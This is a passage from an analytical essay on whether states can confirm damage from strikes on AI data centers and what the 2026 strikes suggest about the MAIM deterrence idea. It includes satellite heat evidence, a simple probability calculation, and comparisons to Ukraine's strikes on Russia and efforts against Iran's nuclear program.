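The evidence from the Moscow refinery in Kapotnya was contradictory. A satellite image from July 27, about six weeks after a strike, showed nearly all the refinery's main units cold, which suggested a long shutdown. But fuel sales from its rail station had resumed in late June. The refinery might have stopped briefly for repairs when the satellite passed, or the fuel might have come from elsewhere. Meduza had only one image from after the strike and couldn't afford more.

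A government could take far more pictures and use the heat from a gigawatt campus's outdoor cooling equipment to estimate how much of the site was running. But it could learn little from that heat about what the chips were calculating or whether the developer had moved its training run. The owner could also keep undamaged halls switched off to make the damage look worse, or run chips on useless work to make it look smaller.

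A cold site is weak evidence of success. Suppose the attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that it has ruined enough hardware to stop the project for months. If it has, the site will certainly be cold the next day. If it hasn't, there is still a 60% chance that the site will be cold, because the owner has cut the power for safety, as happened in the UAE. Seeing a cold site then raises the attacker's estimate only to

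0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 62.5%.

Images taken over several weeks would reveal more, but they still couldn't show whether the training run had continued elsewhere. Meduza could check its images against fuel sales, but a run has no daily output that outsiders can track. Even after the Yandex strikes, the company and outside investigators disagreed about the damage.

Without better information from spies or intercepted messages, the attacker may stop too soon or strike again unnecessarily. Repeated strikes would make retaliation more likely and weaken the argument that a quick, limited attack on a remote site could end the danger.

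### What the strikes of 2026 add

Clancy and Naugle write that many of the risks in their model were still hypothetical when they began their study in January 2026. The strikes that followed show that states will hit data centers during a war, even when the military benefit is doubtful.

A threat to strike is more believable when a war is already under way, because the attacker risks only the retaliation that its strike would add. Ukraine hit data centers in Russia, a nuclear-armed country, but Russia had already been bombing Ukraine for more than four years and had attacked Ukrainian data centers first. One more Ukrainian strike probably led to little additional retaliation. Delaney expects that an attack on American AI infrastructure would likewise seem less outlandish if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan.

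None of this shows that a state would start a war with a nuclear power to stop an AI project. Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 attackers was trying to prevent superintelligence.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. Those efforts are a closer precedent for attacking a project before it is finished, and they show that a state may use bombs as well as sabotage. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.
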